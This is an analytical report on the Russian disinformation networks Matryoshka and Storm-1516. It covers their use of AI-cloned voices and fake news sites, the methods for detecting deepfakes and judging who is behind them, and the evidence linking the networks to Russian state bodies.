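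Money may also be a motive. Maristany de las Casas points out that media attention can show the operation's funders that it is relevant. The operators may therefore want headlines even when the fakes persuade nobody. These explanations are compatible, but the publicity motive best explains why the operators combine public tags with private emails and why they don't care whether an outlet calls the story false.

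### The move to Bluesky and TikTok

In the summer of 2024 the operation turned to the Paris Olympics and then to the American presidential election. Around the end of the year it began to appear on Bluesky, where many X users had moved. AFP used Bot Blocker's data to identify about 50 of the operation's posts there. Most of them repeated material from X, but some appeared on Bluesky first. Valentin Chatelet of the Atlantic Council thought the operators were testing how far their posts would spread and how quickly the platform would remove them.

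Bluesky also made impersonation easier, because the university staff and political candidates whose identities the operation stole there had no real Bluesky accounts they could use to contradict the fake ones. Fecher and colleagues found that the impostor accounts promoted right-wing German politics in the weeks around the 2025 federal election. The operation could therefore use an academic's voice in a video or an academic's name on an account that spread one.

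The operation later took over real people's accounts on Bluesky, as it had on X. Darren Linvill of Clemson said he had tracked at least "a couple of hundred" hacked accounts and believed the true number was far higher, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*. Clemson attributed the campaign to Matryoshka. Bluesky said that most of the accounts were old and dormant, and that the hackers had probably used passwords from earlier data leaks, since nobody had broken into its own systems. Unlike an impersonating account, a stolen one has a genuine name, photograph and early posts.

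The operation moved to TikTok in two steps. By September 2024, Telegram channels were carrying fake TikTok videos made to look as if well-known media had posted them. The operation's own TikTok accounts appeared in May 2025, and researchers initially found only 13.

By then output had grown from 19 fakes a month in the year to June 2024 to about 73 a month. The later figure is based on the 587 fakes that CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted for their June 2025 report. They counted each fake once, however many accounts shared it.

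### The German elections of 2026

The Matryoshka network ran a campaign before Germany's state and municipal elections in September 2026. ISD's analysts collected 269 posts on X between 24 June and 1 September that attacked the federal government or candidates from the established parties. Of these, 103 were about the elections in general and 94 were about Saxony-Anhalt. None attacked the far-right Alternative for Germany or the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want to end sanctions against Russia.

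The posts appeared on 21 days, all of them weekdays. If the operators had picked 21 days at random from the ten-week period, the chance of avoiding every Saturday and Sunday would have been less than one in 5,000. They posted between 9 am and 9 pm German time, with about 61 per cent of posts between 3 pm and 7 pm, often in bursts with eight minutes between posts. The emails of 2023 and 2024 had followed a similar working week. This looks like paid work, although the schedule alone does not identify the employer.

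A typical post had a one-sentence false claim, a fake news video or picture, and a long row of tags. One post tagged 16 media organisations. The operation copied the branding of 31 outlets, 20 of them German, but the great majority of the 269 posts were in English. Only seven were in German, and another seven were in Spanish.

English is a strange choice for posts meant to influence a vote in Magdeburg. ISD sees it as a sign of limited effort, which is reasonable because the operators also misspelled names and assigned candidates to the wrong parties. But English makes more sense if the posts are mainly for journalists and foreign audiences, because international newsrooms can understand them immediately and the same post can be used in several countries.

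ISD found that the operation had largely reused themes from its campaigns around elections in Hungary and Armenia, changing the targets. A few accusations were specific to Germany, such as the claim that a popular movement wanted to divide the country again. The operators also tried several accusations against the same person, which ISD compares to throwing things at a wall to see what sticks. Over three weeks they accused one candidate of the party Die Linke of antisemitism, of sharing content that demeaned disabled people, of organising political violence and of sexually abusing animals.

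France has received similar attention. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, a NewsGuard analysis mostly about Storm-1516, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 57 Matryoshka videos aimed at France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose more than sevenfold, from 3.75 to about 28.5.

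Two busy months may not represent the whole year, and France was about to hold municipal elections in March. NewsGuard's figures also cover only videos about France and Germany, so they can't be combined with CheckFirst's count of everything the operation made or with ISD's count of posts. They do show that when the BBC published its article about Alan Read, on the same day as NewsGuard's analysis, Matryoshka was making far more videos about the two countries than it had the year before.

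## How such a video is shown to be fake and traced to a network

The King's College London reel and Alan Read's own denial show almost conclusively that he didn't speak the words in the video, but neither is evidence that Russia was involved. To establish that, analysts have to match the video to others and then work out who made those.

### The original recording and the speaker

The most reliable way to expose a doctored video is to find the footage it came from. A checker runs still frames from the clip through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. Searching for the speaker's name or a phrase from the start of the video may also work. If the original turns up, the checker can play the two versions together to see where they differ. The Insider and Bot Blocker did this for several of Matryoshka's videos of academics, and the BBC identified the college's reel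 as the source of the Read footage.

Finding the original footage proves that someone edited the video, but not that the added speech is fake. Documentary makers often play part of an interview over archive footage, and an off-screen voice could come from another genuine recording of the same person. This method also fails if the owner has deleted the original, or if there never was one, as with the AI-generated young women in the Polish clips.

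Asking the speaker fills most of that gap, and both Ronald Hutton and Read denied saying the words in their videos. A denial is weaker evidence when the speaker has a reason to lie, as a politician caught in an embarrassing recording would. Read had no obvious reason to lie, and the speech had nothing to do with his work. Denials are also less clear when a fake stays close to the person's real views. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek minister, complained that AI copies of him said "things I might have said, sometimes mixed in with things I would never say". The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es quotes him in its investigation *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes*.

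### What listeners can hear

Most people who come across a clip judge it only by listening, which is an unreliable way to detect a fake. In the voice-clone study described earlier, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested 604 people using clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. The service needed only each speaker's answers to two prompts, and the clips averaged a little over five seconds.

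The 304 people who compared pairs of clips were not told that some of the voices might be artificial, and they usually judged a clone and its original to be the same person. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same" only 11 per cent of the time, so listeners were not simply giving that answer to every pair.

The other 300 people, who judged single clips, recognised 67.4 per cent of the real voices but only 60.8 per cent of the clones. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips were somewhat easier to judge, which should help with a political speech.

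Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to test how well people recognise fakes made with newer software. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about real speech and the output of 138 speech generators. They identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, compared with 72.9 per cent in a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell further, from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Commercial services produced the most convincing fakes, and players caught only 61.3 per cent of them, close to the figure that Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs. Overall accuracy improved slightly with practice, from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after the fifteenth.

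Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing fakes but have become more suspicious of real recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with the measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, F is the share of real clips that they call fake, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. With the published percentages, d′ falls from about 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. The players were therefore worse at telling real from fake, as well as more suspicious. (The newer study also used newer collections of real speech, which may have been harder to judge.)

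Knowing the speaker may not help much either. The international relations scholar John Mearsheimer wrote in February 2026 that some deepfakes of him fooled even people close to him.

### Automatic detectors

An audio detector gives each clip a score, and a higher score means the speech is more likely to be synthetic. Developers train the detector on labelled examples of real and fake speech, and it learns small regularities that people may not hear. The user picks a threshold and treats any clip that scores above it as fake.

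This leads to two kinds of error. The false alarm rate, A(t), is the share of real clips above the threshold t, and the miss rate, M(t), is the share of fakes below it. Raising t lowers the false alarm rate and increases the miss rate. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where A(t) = M(t). At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5 per cent flags one real clip in 20 and misses one fake in 20.

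Another common measure, AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered online. They collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, along with videos and images. Users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, had flagged each item in 2024 as possibly manipulated. Seven people then labelled the material, mainly by tracing its sources, and discarded anything they couldn't settle. The team leader rechecked 342 audio items and disagreed with the first labeller about whether an item was real or fake in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This suggests that people who can look for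 a source do far better than people who can only listen, although agreement doesn't prove that the labels were accurate.

The researchers ran three open-source audio detectors on the collection. The detectors' AUC, which had been close to 1 on earlier test sets, fell by an average of 48 per cent. No open-source model for audio, video or images scored above 0.58. Commercial products did better than the open-source models but worse than forensic analysts, and none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to a summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

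The test was unusually hard because people mostly submitted clips that had puzzled them. But it also favoured the commercial audio detectors, because when labellers could not trace an audio clip, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The open-source detectors had probably learned the quirks of laboratory recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that detectors with 99 per cent accuracy on a standard laboratory test had equal error rates above 50 per cent on outside recordings, which is worse than chance. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detection tools on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple changes to a file could make them give wrong results.

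The best products have probably improved since 2024. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one of them, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95 per cent. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, but only about 84 per cent of the time for two types of generator, one of which dominates open-source voice software.

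Even an error rate of 5 per cent matters a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans every upload, 1 per cent of uploads are fake, and the detector makes each kind of error 5 per cent of the time. The share of flagged clips that are really fake is then

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

Five out of six alarms would be false. If a fact-checker submits only clips that already have an even chance of being fake, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore more useful for checking suspicious clips than for searching for fakes.

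Matryoshka's academic videos are also harder to detect because they begin with a real voice, so a single score for the whole soundtrack mixes the genuine greeting with the cloned speech. Scoring the sound in segments of a few seconds, as Chandra and colleagues did, could show where the voice changes. A detector that examined only the picture might find nothing wrong, since the footage of the speaker is real.

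### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a mark that a generator adds to its own output. It can be visible, like the one on Sora 2's videos, or hidden in the sound. In a simple hidden version, the software adds a faint pattern, w, to the audio, y, and releases

y′ = y + αw,

where α is small enough that nobody hears the change. Anyone with the secret key that produced w can test whether a recording contains it. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) contrasts watermarks with passive methods, which look for inconsistencies in unmarked audio.

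A watermark is strong evidence that a clip is synthetic, but a missing one does very little to show that the clip is genuine, because an operator can choose software that doesn't add one or crop out a visible logo, and heavy compression may damage a hidden pattern. If the images in the Read video were all genuine, only the voice could have carried a generator's watermark.

Labels that uploaders apply are even weaker, because they depend on the uploader's honesty. Maldita.es found deepfakes of Mearsheimer on 15 YouTube channels, but only six used the platform's "altered or synthetic content" label, and not on every video.

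Signed records of origin identify genuine files rather than fakes. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed. The best-known standard, C2PA, can also record edits to the file.

If the college had digitally signed its reel, a journalist could have confirmed the original quickly, and the doctored copy could not have passed the same check. But most online video has no signed record, and platforms often remove such records when they process an upload, so a missing signature is no reason to call a video fake. A valid signature shows where a file came from but doesn't prove that its content is true.

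### Matching a clip to a network

To decide who made a fake, analysts look for traits that it shares with earlier ones. How much a trait counts depends on how rare it is elsewhere. In terms of probability,

odds after = odds before × P(trait | this network) / P(trait | someone else).

A cloned academic voice is weak evidence that a video came from the network, because supplement sellers also use cloned voices. The full Matryoshka format, with a real greeting followed by a cut to stock footage, is more distinctive, but anyone who has read about it could copy it.

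An old, dormant account that suddenly posts about Ukraine is suspicious, but the companies that sell such accounts also sell them to ordinary spammers. Posts with the same caption within minutes of each other are good evidence of coordination, and the office-hours schedule described earlier suggests paid staff, but neither identifies the people involved. Reuse of the same doctored clip, as with James Marsters's Cameo video, is stronger evidence that two campaigns are connected, unless the second user downloaded it from the first.

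Translation errors can reveal the language in which a post was first written. Maristany de las Casas found a Spanish-language post that identified a candidate from Saxony-Anhalt as a member of the "SvDP". Germany has no such party. The candidate belonged to the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP), whose Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, is abbreviated SvDP. Most likely, someone wrote the text in Russian and a translation program kept the abbreviation in the Spanish version.

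The slip is good evidence of a Russian-speaking author, but it doesn't show who employed that person. Someone could also have planted it to incriminate Russia, though an abbreviation in a single Spanish post would be an odd way to do that. The Polish government's spokesman, Adam Szlapka, made a similar argument about the videos calling for Poland to leave the European Union, saying a careful observer could spot "Russian syntax" in them. Unusual syntax is more open to dispute than an abbreviation that exists only in Russian.

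ISD advises analysts to combine such indicators instead of treating any one of them as proof. But analysts should not count indicators with the same cause as separate evidence. If an operator buys a batch of old accounts, the accounts' age and sudden change of subject both result from that purchase.

### NewsGuard's judgement on the Read video

According to the BBC, NewsGuard noticed "common patterns" which suggested that Matryoshka, a network responsible for earlier fakes, was "likely" behind this one too. The article linked Matryoshka to a wave of synthetic videos attacking Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, during the country's 2025 election campaign. The BBC does not list the patterns, and NewsGuard does not appear to have published a fuller account, so the word "likely" is the only public indication of how confident it was.

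The known facts about the video fit that judgement. It used a university reel in which Read introduces himself, it attacked Macron, and an obscure account tagged Read. It also came to light when Matryoshka was producing far more videos about France and Germany than before. But some of these traits are common in fakes with no known connection to Russia.

Maldita.es found more than 200 of the Mearsheimer videos, in Spanish, on channels created between October 2025 and January 2026. In them, Mearsheimer appeared to comment on subjects such as Gaza and the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The channels sometimes shared authorship of a video, and one later switched to posting stories in Russian. Someone looking only for a faked academic, political content, coordinated accounts and a Russian connection might well have suspected Matryoshka.

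The details suggest that the Mearsheimer videos have a different origin from Matryoshka's. Mearsheimer usually appeared in the same clothes against the same background, whereas Matryoshka's academics tend to disappear from the screen after their greeting. One of the network's videos showed HeyGen, a commercial video generator, on a computer screen. Maldita.es used HeyGen to make a similar video in minutes, because the software's gallery already contained Mearsheimer's likeness under the name David.

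Another clue was that somebody in the network was working on an online shop with a Pakistani telephone number. Four of the channels then began posting videos about life in Pakistan. Some of these videos replaced deepfakes at the same web addresses and so kept the deepfakes' view counts. Experts told Maldita.es that the makers probably wanted to build channels that could earn money later, although none was doing so by 11 February 2026. The evidence for Pakistan is circumstantial, but it is more specific than anything that might link the channels to Russia. Maldita.es also does not report any mass tagging of newsrooms, one of Matryoshka's most distinctive tactics.

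NewsGuard's attribution would be strong if the Read video shared accounts, captions or files with known Matryoshka posts, but a cloned professor and a political speech would not be enough to link it to the network. NewsGuard has long experience with Matryoshka but has not published its evidence, so moderate confidence in the link seems right.

### From Matryoshka to the Kremlin

Matryoshka can be linked to pro-Kremlin interests with high confidence. The operation has attacked Ukraine and its supporters since 2023, and its recent German campaign did not attack the two parties that want to end sanctions on Russia. In 2024 Viginum found that nearly all the fakes it traced had first appeared on Russian-language Telegram channels, with original text in Russian. It concluded that Matryoshka met its criteria for foreign digital interference.

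A video can serve the Kremlin's interests without having been made on its orders, however. A contractor, an intelligence unit or a group of enthusiasts could all produce one. ISD called the operation "Russia-aligned" in 2025, a term that leaves open who directs it.

Attempts to name the organisation behind it usually begin with Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign best known for cloning the websites of Western news outlets. Viginum calls the campaign RRN, after one of its sites. Two of Doppelgänger's earlier videos, both posing as work by the French newspaper Le Figaro, closely resembled Matryoshka's fake news reports. One, from March 2023, blamed the United States and Britain for sabotaging the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The other, from October 2023, accused Israel of using fake videos to justify its intervention in Gaza. Viginum suggested that the same people might have made the fakes for both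 campaigns.

Viginum also pointed to documents published by The Washington Post, in which a Telegram channel that had carried Matryoshka's material appeared repeatedly in tables kept by a "Centre S". The newspaper said Centre S might have ties to Russia's Presidential Administration. But Viginum had no technical evidence connecting the people who ran Matryoshka with the outsiders it thought might have made the videos, so the link to a named organisation was only a reasonable hypothesis.

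### The Social Design Agency

Later findings have strengthened the case against one Moscow company, the Social Design Agency. In November 2024, Recorded Future (2024) reported that Matryoshka shared infrastructure with Doppelgänger, the kind of technical link Viginum had lacked. But two operations can share a supplier without sharing managers, and Recorded Future treated these two as distinct. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based research organisation, goes further and describes Matryoshka as a "side-operation" of a wider campaign run by the agency and another Russian company, Struktura. Alethea attributed a related network of X accounts to the agency with "moderate confidence".

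The most direct attribution came in May 2026. The Clemson researchers who had tied the hijacked Bluesky accounts to Matryoshka also linked that campaign to the Social Design Agency, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One video, posted from a Hollywood film-maker's account, used AI to make a Canadian police official seem to criticise Macron, so its target and method were much like those in the Read case. The article does not describe Clemson's evidence for the link to the agency, and the agency did not respond to a request for comment. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) notes that AFP also reported the link, but AFP's report apparently concerns the same campaign, so it adds little independent support.

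Leaked records could provide firmer evidence, as they have for another fake. In June 2025 a video posing as an Al Arabiya news report claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) describes an internal report found among files from a communications platform used by staff of both the Kremlin and the Social Design Agency. File data dated the report to 9 June, days after the video appeared, and it mentioned 19 "project contractors" who had spread the story abroad. A contractor might exaggerate its success or claim credit for someone else's work, but such a document is still much more direct evidence of who was responsible than a resemblance between videos. RFE/RL does not connect the Burj Khalifa video with Matryoshka, and no comparable document about the Read video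 is public.

Sources also disagree about who runs Doppelgänger. The Insider names the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the Ministry of Defence, citing an investigation by the German outlet CORRECTIV that traced the campaign's digital trail to the ministry. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) names the Social Design Agency, acting for the Presidential Administration. These are different chains of command, since the GRU is part of the armed forces and the Presidential Administration is a civilian office.

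The British account has more support. American court filings from 2024 also described the agency's work as directed by the Presidential Administration, and the leaked files show its staff sharing a platform with Kremlin employees. Both accounts could be partly right if the agency ran the campaign using military infrastructure, but neither source shows that it did. The British paper does not mention Matryoshka, so its attribution of Doppelgänger applies to the Read video only if the same people manage both operations.

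The evidence therefore supports moderate confidence in a link between Matryoshka and the Social Design Agency. In September 2026, Maristany de las Casas was still urging the German authorities to work towards publicly naming who is behind Matryoshka.

Attributing the Read video to the Social Design Agency is less certain than attributing it to Matryoshka, because it requires a second inference. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Matryoshka made the video and, if it did, a 70 per cent chance that the agency was responsible. The chance that both are true is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. NewsGuard's published judgement covers only the link to Matryoshka, and no researcher appears to have publicly named the agency as the video's maker.

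## Storm-1516, the network linked to the former troll factory

There is much more public evidence about who runs Storm-1516, the other network in the BBC article, than about who runs Matryoshka. It includes payment records, leaked messages and findings by several governments. The network's history begins with Yevgeny Prigozhin's businesses.

### From Prigozhin's businesses to Storm-1516

Prigozhin was behind both the Internet Research Agency, which was the troll factory, and a separate business, the private military company Wagner. The Clemson researchers Linvill and Warren (2025) write in *Ukraine* that he founded the agency in 2014 to spread disinformation about the new conflict in Crimea and Donbas. The agency became notorious for its part in the 2016 US election, but Ukraine was by far the most common target of the posts that platforms later attributed to it.

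In 2021 Prigozhin set up the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which says it documents human rights abuses in Western countries. Linvill and Warren believe it has also recruited foreign influencers to spread Russian falsehoods. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023. Storm-1516's first known story appeared the same month. In it, a fictitious journalist called Mohammed al-Alawi claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a property in an Egyptian resort for five million dollars.

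That story is the earliest of 77 operations in a May 2025 report by Viginum, an agency of the French defence secretariat SGDSN. Viginum thinks parts of Prigozhin's propaganda business began working for Storm-1516 during the reorganisation after his death. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because work on the first story may have begun before he died.

Direct cooperation between the two operations is stronger evidence. Viginum attributes the website azov-france.fr, registered on 20 October 2023, with high confidence to Project Lakhta, another name for the troll factory's operation. Ten days after the registration, Storm-1516 released a video of a supposed Algerian recruit to Ukraine's Azov battalion, apparently to draw attention to the site. Storm-1516 promoted another Lakhta site that December. Lakhta's accounts on X were the first to post two of Storm-1516's stories and helped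 to spread others.

Storm-1516 and Lakhta also share methods. Both hired amateur actors, planted comments under articles on Western news sites and paid African outlets to publish their stories. At least 17 of the outlets Storm-1516 used had previously carried Lakhta material. Influencers with ties to the foundation repeat almost every Storm-1516 story. The Telegram channel that usually introduces the stories to Russian speakers once appeared on a list of bloggers kept by RIA FAN, Prigozhin's main news outlet.

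Microsoft went further in 2024, calling Storm-1516 an offshoot of the troll factory and suggesting that "veterans" of the agency might be running it from St Petersburg. Viginum could not confirm all of this. The two groups could use the same methods and African websites without being in contact, because anyone can copy a published method and a website can take money from more than one customer. Their joint operations are much harder to explain without contact. But the people whom researchers name come mainly from Prigozhin's foundation and media companies, so the evidence for a shared network is stronger than the evidence that former troll factory employees make the videos.

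### The scandal and the witness

Clemson described the network in December 2023, before it had a name. (A later report by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research lab, dates the network's first activity to August 2024, which must be an error.) In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) compared the network's method to money laundering, in which criminals pass money through respectable businesses to hide its source. The KGB had similarly planted a letter in an Indian newspaper in 1983, claiming that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Soviet propaganda could then cite the newspaper.

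A Storm-1516 operation begins with an invented scandal. The most common one, which Viginum found in 14 of the 77 operations, is that Zelensky and his circle have stolen Western aid to buy luxuries. The supposed purchases included a casino in Cyprus, a hotel in Courchevel and Hitler's mountain retreat. No researcher has reported that AI chooses these stories. An unnamed French official told NewsGuard that the operators "read our press" and understood French debates fairly well.

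Viginum estimates that the operators recruited people for more than half of the operations, to play a whistleblower, read a voice-over or act in a staged scene. They used an Arabic speaker for a story about Islamic State fighters and a Spanish speaker for one about cocaine in Argentina. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, filmed twice in Paris and once in Courchevel. The acting is often poor. Many performers just read out a script, and most of those in the French and English videos have a strong East European accent.

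The network has used AI in place of some actors since at least February 2024. Its earlier whistleblowers often hid their faces, but an AI-generated one can look straight into the camera. In October 2024, a video appeared to show a man called Matthew Metro accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of assaulting him at school. Metro had attended the school, but the video was probably a deepfake, perhaps based on photographs from his social media accounts. A deepfake also avoids the risk that somebody will recognise the actor, as had happened a year earlier.

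### How the story is laundered

In that earlier case, a woman claimed to be a former intern at Cartier in New York who had served Olena Zelenska, the Ukrainian president's wife. She briefly showed a receipt for $1.1 million. A YouTube account posted the video on 30 September 2023. Within a week, the Italian site Open identified her as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

On 2 October NetAfrique, a news site in Burkina Faso, published the story, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. One was The Nation in Nigeria, which listed it as sponsored content, though readers who arrived from social media would not have seen the label. Dozens of Russian outlets then cited The Nation as their source. Meanwhile, an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, sent the story to right-leaning influencers, one of whom posted a thread about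 it the next day.

Viginum found that at least half of the operations used foreign media this way. The South African, a news site, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros to publish a false story about Germany accepting 1.9 million Kenyan workers. AI can write such an article, but somebody still has to find a willing outlet and pay it.

The network uses AI much more on its own websites. Viginum linked 293 sites to CopyCop, a collection of fake news outlets that it says is administered by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. Most of their content is real news reworded by AI, so an invented scandal appears among ordinary articles. AI can fill sites faster than any human staff could, and Dougan registered at least 84 domain names on 10 May 2024 alone.

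The Gnida Project, a research team that publishes on Substack, reports that since 2025 Storm-1516's operators have mostly built a disposable site for each story, except in large election campaigns (gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*). Huet and colleagues found that since July 2025 many of these sites have copied the name and logo of a real news outlet. Unlike an invented local newspaper, a copy can benefit from an existing reputation.

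Influencers then take the story to a larger audience. The person behind the X account AlphaFox78 admitted receiving $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in Russia's consulate in Sydney, for a post. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) cites an unnamed French official as saying that the network had moved from bots to paying cooperative accounts per click. The operators are paying to reach an audience that already trusts the person posting.

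Sometimes a public figure repeats the story without being paid. In November 2023 the network claimed that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for 75 million dollars. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, repeated the claim when explaining his opposition to more aid for Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, also repeated it, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The brokers selling the yachts denied that the purchase had taken place. AI has no obvious role at this last stage, because the politician has to want to use the story.

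### The Macron–Epstein forgery

The false February 2026 story about Macron and Jeffrey Epstein followed most of these steps. The US Justice Department had just released a large set of files on Epstein, the late American sex offender. Few people could read them all, so ordinary readers could not easily rule out a forged email that supposedly came from the files.

The forgers produced screenshots of a supposed exchange from May 2017 between Epstein and Jean-Luc Brunel, a French modelling agent who died in prison in 2022. In it, Brunel seemed to say that he would take "a few boys" to a party organised by Macron, according to *France detects Russia-linked Epstein smear attempt against Macron*, an AFP story published by FOX 41 Yakima. Brunel and Epstein were both dead, so neither could deny having written the messages.

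To publish the emails, the operators registered france-soir.net, an imitation of the real site francesoir.fr. The choice was unusual because the real site, according to Huet and colleagues, often publishes false and misleading material itself. Perhaps the operators thought a sensational accusation would look less out of place there than in a cautious newspaper. For credibility, they used the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a 26-year-old reporter at Le Parisien, and prepared 91 other fake articles under his name, so anyone who clicked on the byline would have found what looked like an established journalist.

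The article appeared on Wednesday 4 February. *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says* (Irish and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that an account tied to Storm-1516 then posted a video on X in the style of a news report, citing an unnamed French government source for its information about the account. According to The Economist, the first account to repost the story was a pro-Russian one that the network often uses to reach French speakers, followed by accounts that Viginum believes were paid.

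NewsGuard wrote to Cousin at 1.22 am on Thursday to warn him that somebody had probably stolen his identity. He later went to the police. The fake site went offline that day after the real France-Soir complained, but the video was still on X on Friday. By then the French foreign ministry had publicly denied the story, and Viginum had exposed the operation. Cousin thought the quick response helped, because most coverage was about the detection rather than the accusation.

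The Justice Department's files do not contain the message, and NewsGuard found no mention of Macron in the hundreds of released emails between Brunel and Epstein. None of these accounts names a politician who repeated the story, so the operation may have failed at that last step.

Nobody has said publicly which parts of the forgery were AI-generated. The 91 extra articles are the most likely, since the network had been using AI to fill its websites for years. The screenshots needed only ordinary editing software. Somebody who had followed the case must have chosen Brunel and acted while the files were in the news.

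### How Storm-1516 differs from Matryoshka

Storm-1516 tries to hide the origin of its stories and reach people who will believe them, whereas Matryoshka attaches its messages to trusted logos and voices, then asks fact-checkers to look at them. Storm-1516's operators spend money on actors, foreign newspapers and influencers, and they produce far less than Matryoshka. In the first two months of 2026, NewsGuard counted four new Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany, compared with Matryoshka's 57 videos.

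Attention from fact-checkers generally helps Matryoshka, but it can ruin a Storm-1516 story by exposing the witness or the fake newspaper. Some outlets that had taken money to publish such stories deleted them after a debunk. However, according to the Gnida Project, leaked reports on two Storm-1516 campaigns highlight debunks and how far they spread. Storm-1516's managers may therefore count corrections as publicity too.

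The networks have also become more alike in that both now imitate news brands and clone voices. Storm-1516's August 2026 campaign against Raphaël Glucksmann used cloned voices and also targeted his partner Léa Salamé and the journalist Edwy Plenel, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary. A cloned voice attacking a French leader could therefore come from either network, though the format of the Read video is much more typical of Matryoshka.

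### John Mark Dougan

Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. Clemson connected him to the network through DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington newspaper and carried the Cartier story. In 2021 the site shared an internet address with Dougan's personal website and several of his other projects, and an early registration record listed its owner as "Mark Dugan". DC Weekly also shared a security certificate with his company. Any one of these links might be a coincidence of shared hosting, but together they are strong evidence tying Dougan to the site.

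He denies any connection with the Russian government. When NewsGuard asked him about Storm-1516 on 26 February 2026, he replied, "Storm? Never heard of it."

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers, after CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen it. According to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), the data included chats, emails, photographs and a simulation of a program that Dougan had built to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI. CORRECTIV's anonymous source said the archive was incomplete. The reporters checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the archive. These checks make wholesale forgery unlikely, but they can't guarantee that every file is genuine.

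According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), the data shows that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank, financed Dougan's work. Dougan had worked with CGE since 2021. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payments for running his fake websites. If Khoroshevsky is a GRU officer, as earlier media reports said, Dougan's claim to have no links with the Russian state is hard to believe. The Insider's own account of the archive, *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), describes Dougan's "rise and fall", and Bernhard also found that Dougan had quarrelled with his employers.

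His present role is less certain. The Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he has run the network's websites since 2025, though it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign. Other people can evidently run the sites without him.

### The GRU's money

The payments suggest a connection to GRU Unit 29155. American agencies hold the unit responsible for attempted coups, sabotage, influence operations and assassination attempts, according to CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*. The unit's suspected link to Storm-1516 is the same Khoroshevsky, whose name most other sources spell Khoroshenky.

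The most detailed official account of the funding is the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, from 31 December 2024. It says the GRU gave money to CGE and a group of "U.S.-based facilitators". The money helped pay for a server running AI tools, at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. CGE wanted its own server because foreign hosting companies might have blocked its work. The Treasury also says a GRU officer directed CGE's head, Valery Korovin, in operations aimed at the 2024 American election.

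The Treasury's statement does not name Storm-1516, Unit 29155 or Dougan. The Gnida Project thinks the facilitators almost certainly include Dougan, even though he lives in Russia. The Treasury's description of the websites and a doctored video about a vice-presidential candidate closely fits Storm-1516, but the Treasury did not publish its evidence.

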